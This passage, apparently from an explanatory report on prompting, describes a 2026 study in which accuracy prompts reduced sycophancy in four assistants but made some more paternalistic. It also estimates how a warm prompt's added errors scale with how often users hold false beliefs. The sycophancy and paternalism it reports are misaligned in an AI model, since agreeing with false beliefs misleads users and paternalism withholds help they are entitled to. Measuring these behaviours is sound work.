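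A plain instruction may avoid some of the side effects of a warm prompt, but it can have others. *FIGS* (2026) tested three prompts asking for accuracy on four recent assistants, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every prompt reduced sycophancy in every assistant, by 22 to 65 percentage points, but a three-sentence version made three of the four assistants more paternalistic. A prompt written by Claude Opus 5.5 caused the fewest paternalistic failures, but left sycophancy 4 to 15 points higher than the researchers' own factual prompt did.

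Directly asking a model for more effort has stronger evidence of improving its writing than any appeal to its preferences. Asking for effort also made texts longer, and the experiment didn't measure whether it made models more agreeable, so it may have other side effects. Users can also avoid the clearest losses in quality without knowing a model's preferences if they don't tie the work to a harmful cause or call the task pointless.

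How much a side effect matters depends on how often it arises. Suppose a warm prompt adds 12 percentage points to the error rate when a user states a false belief, and has no effect otherwise. If 5% of messages contain a false belief, the overall error rate rises by 0.6 points, and a modest improvement elsewhere could make up for it. If half do, as might happen in a service for people worried about their health, the rate rises by 6 points, which a gain in friendliness or polish would be unlikely to justify.
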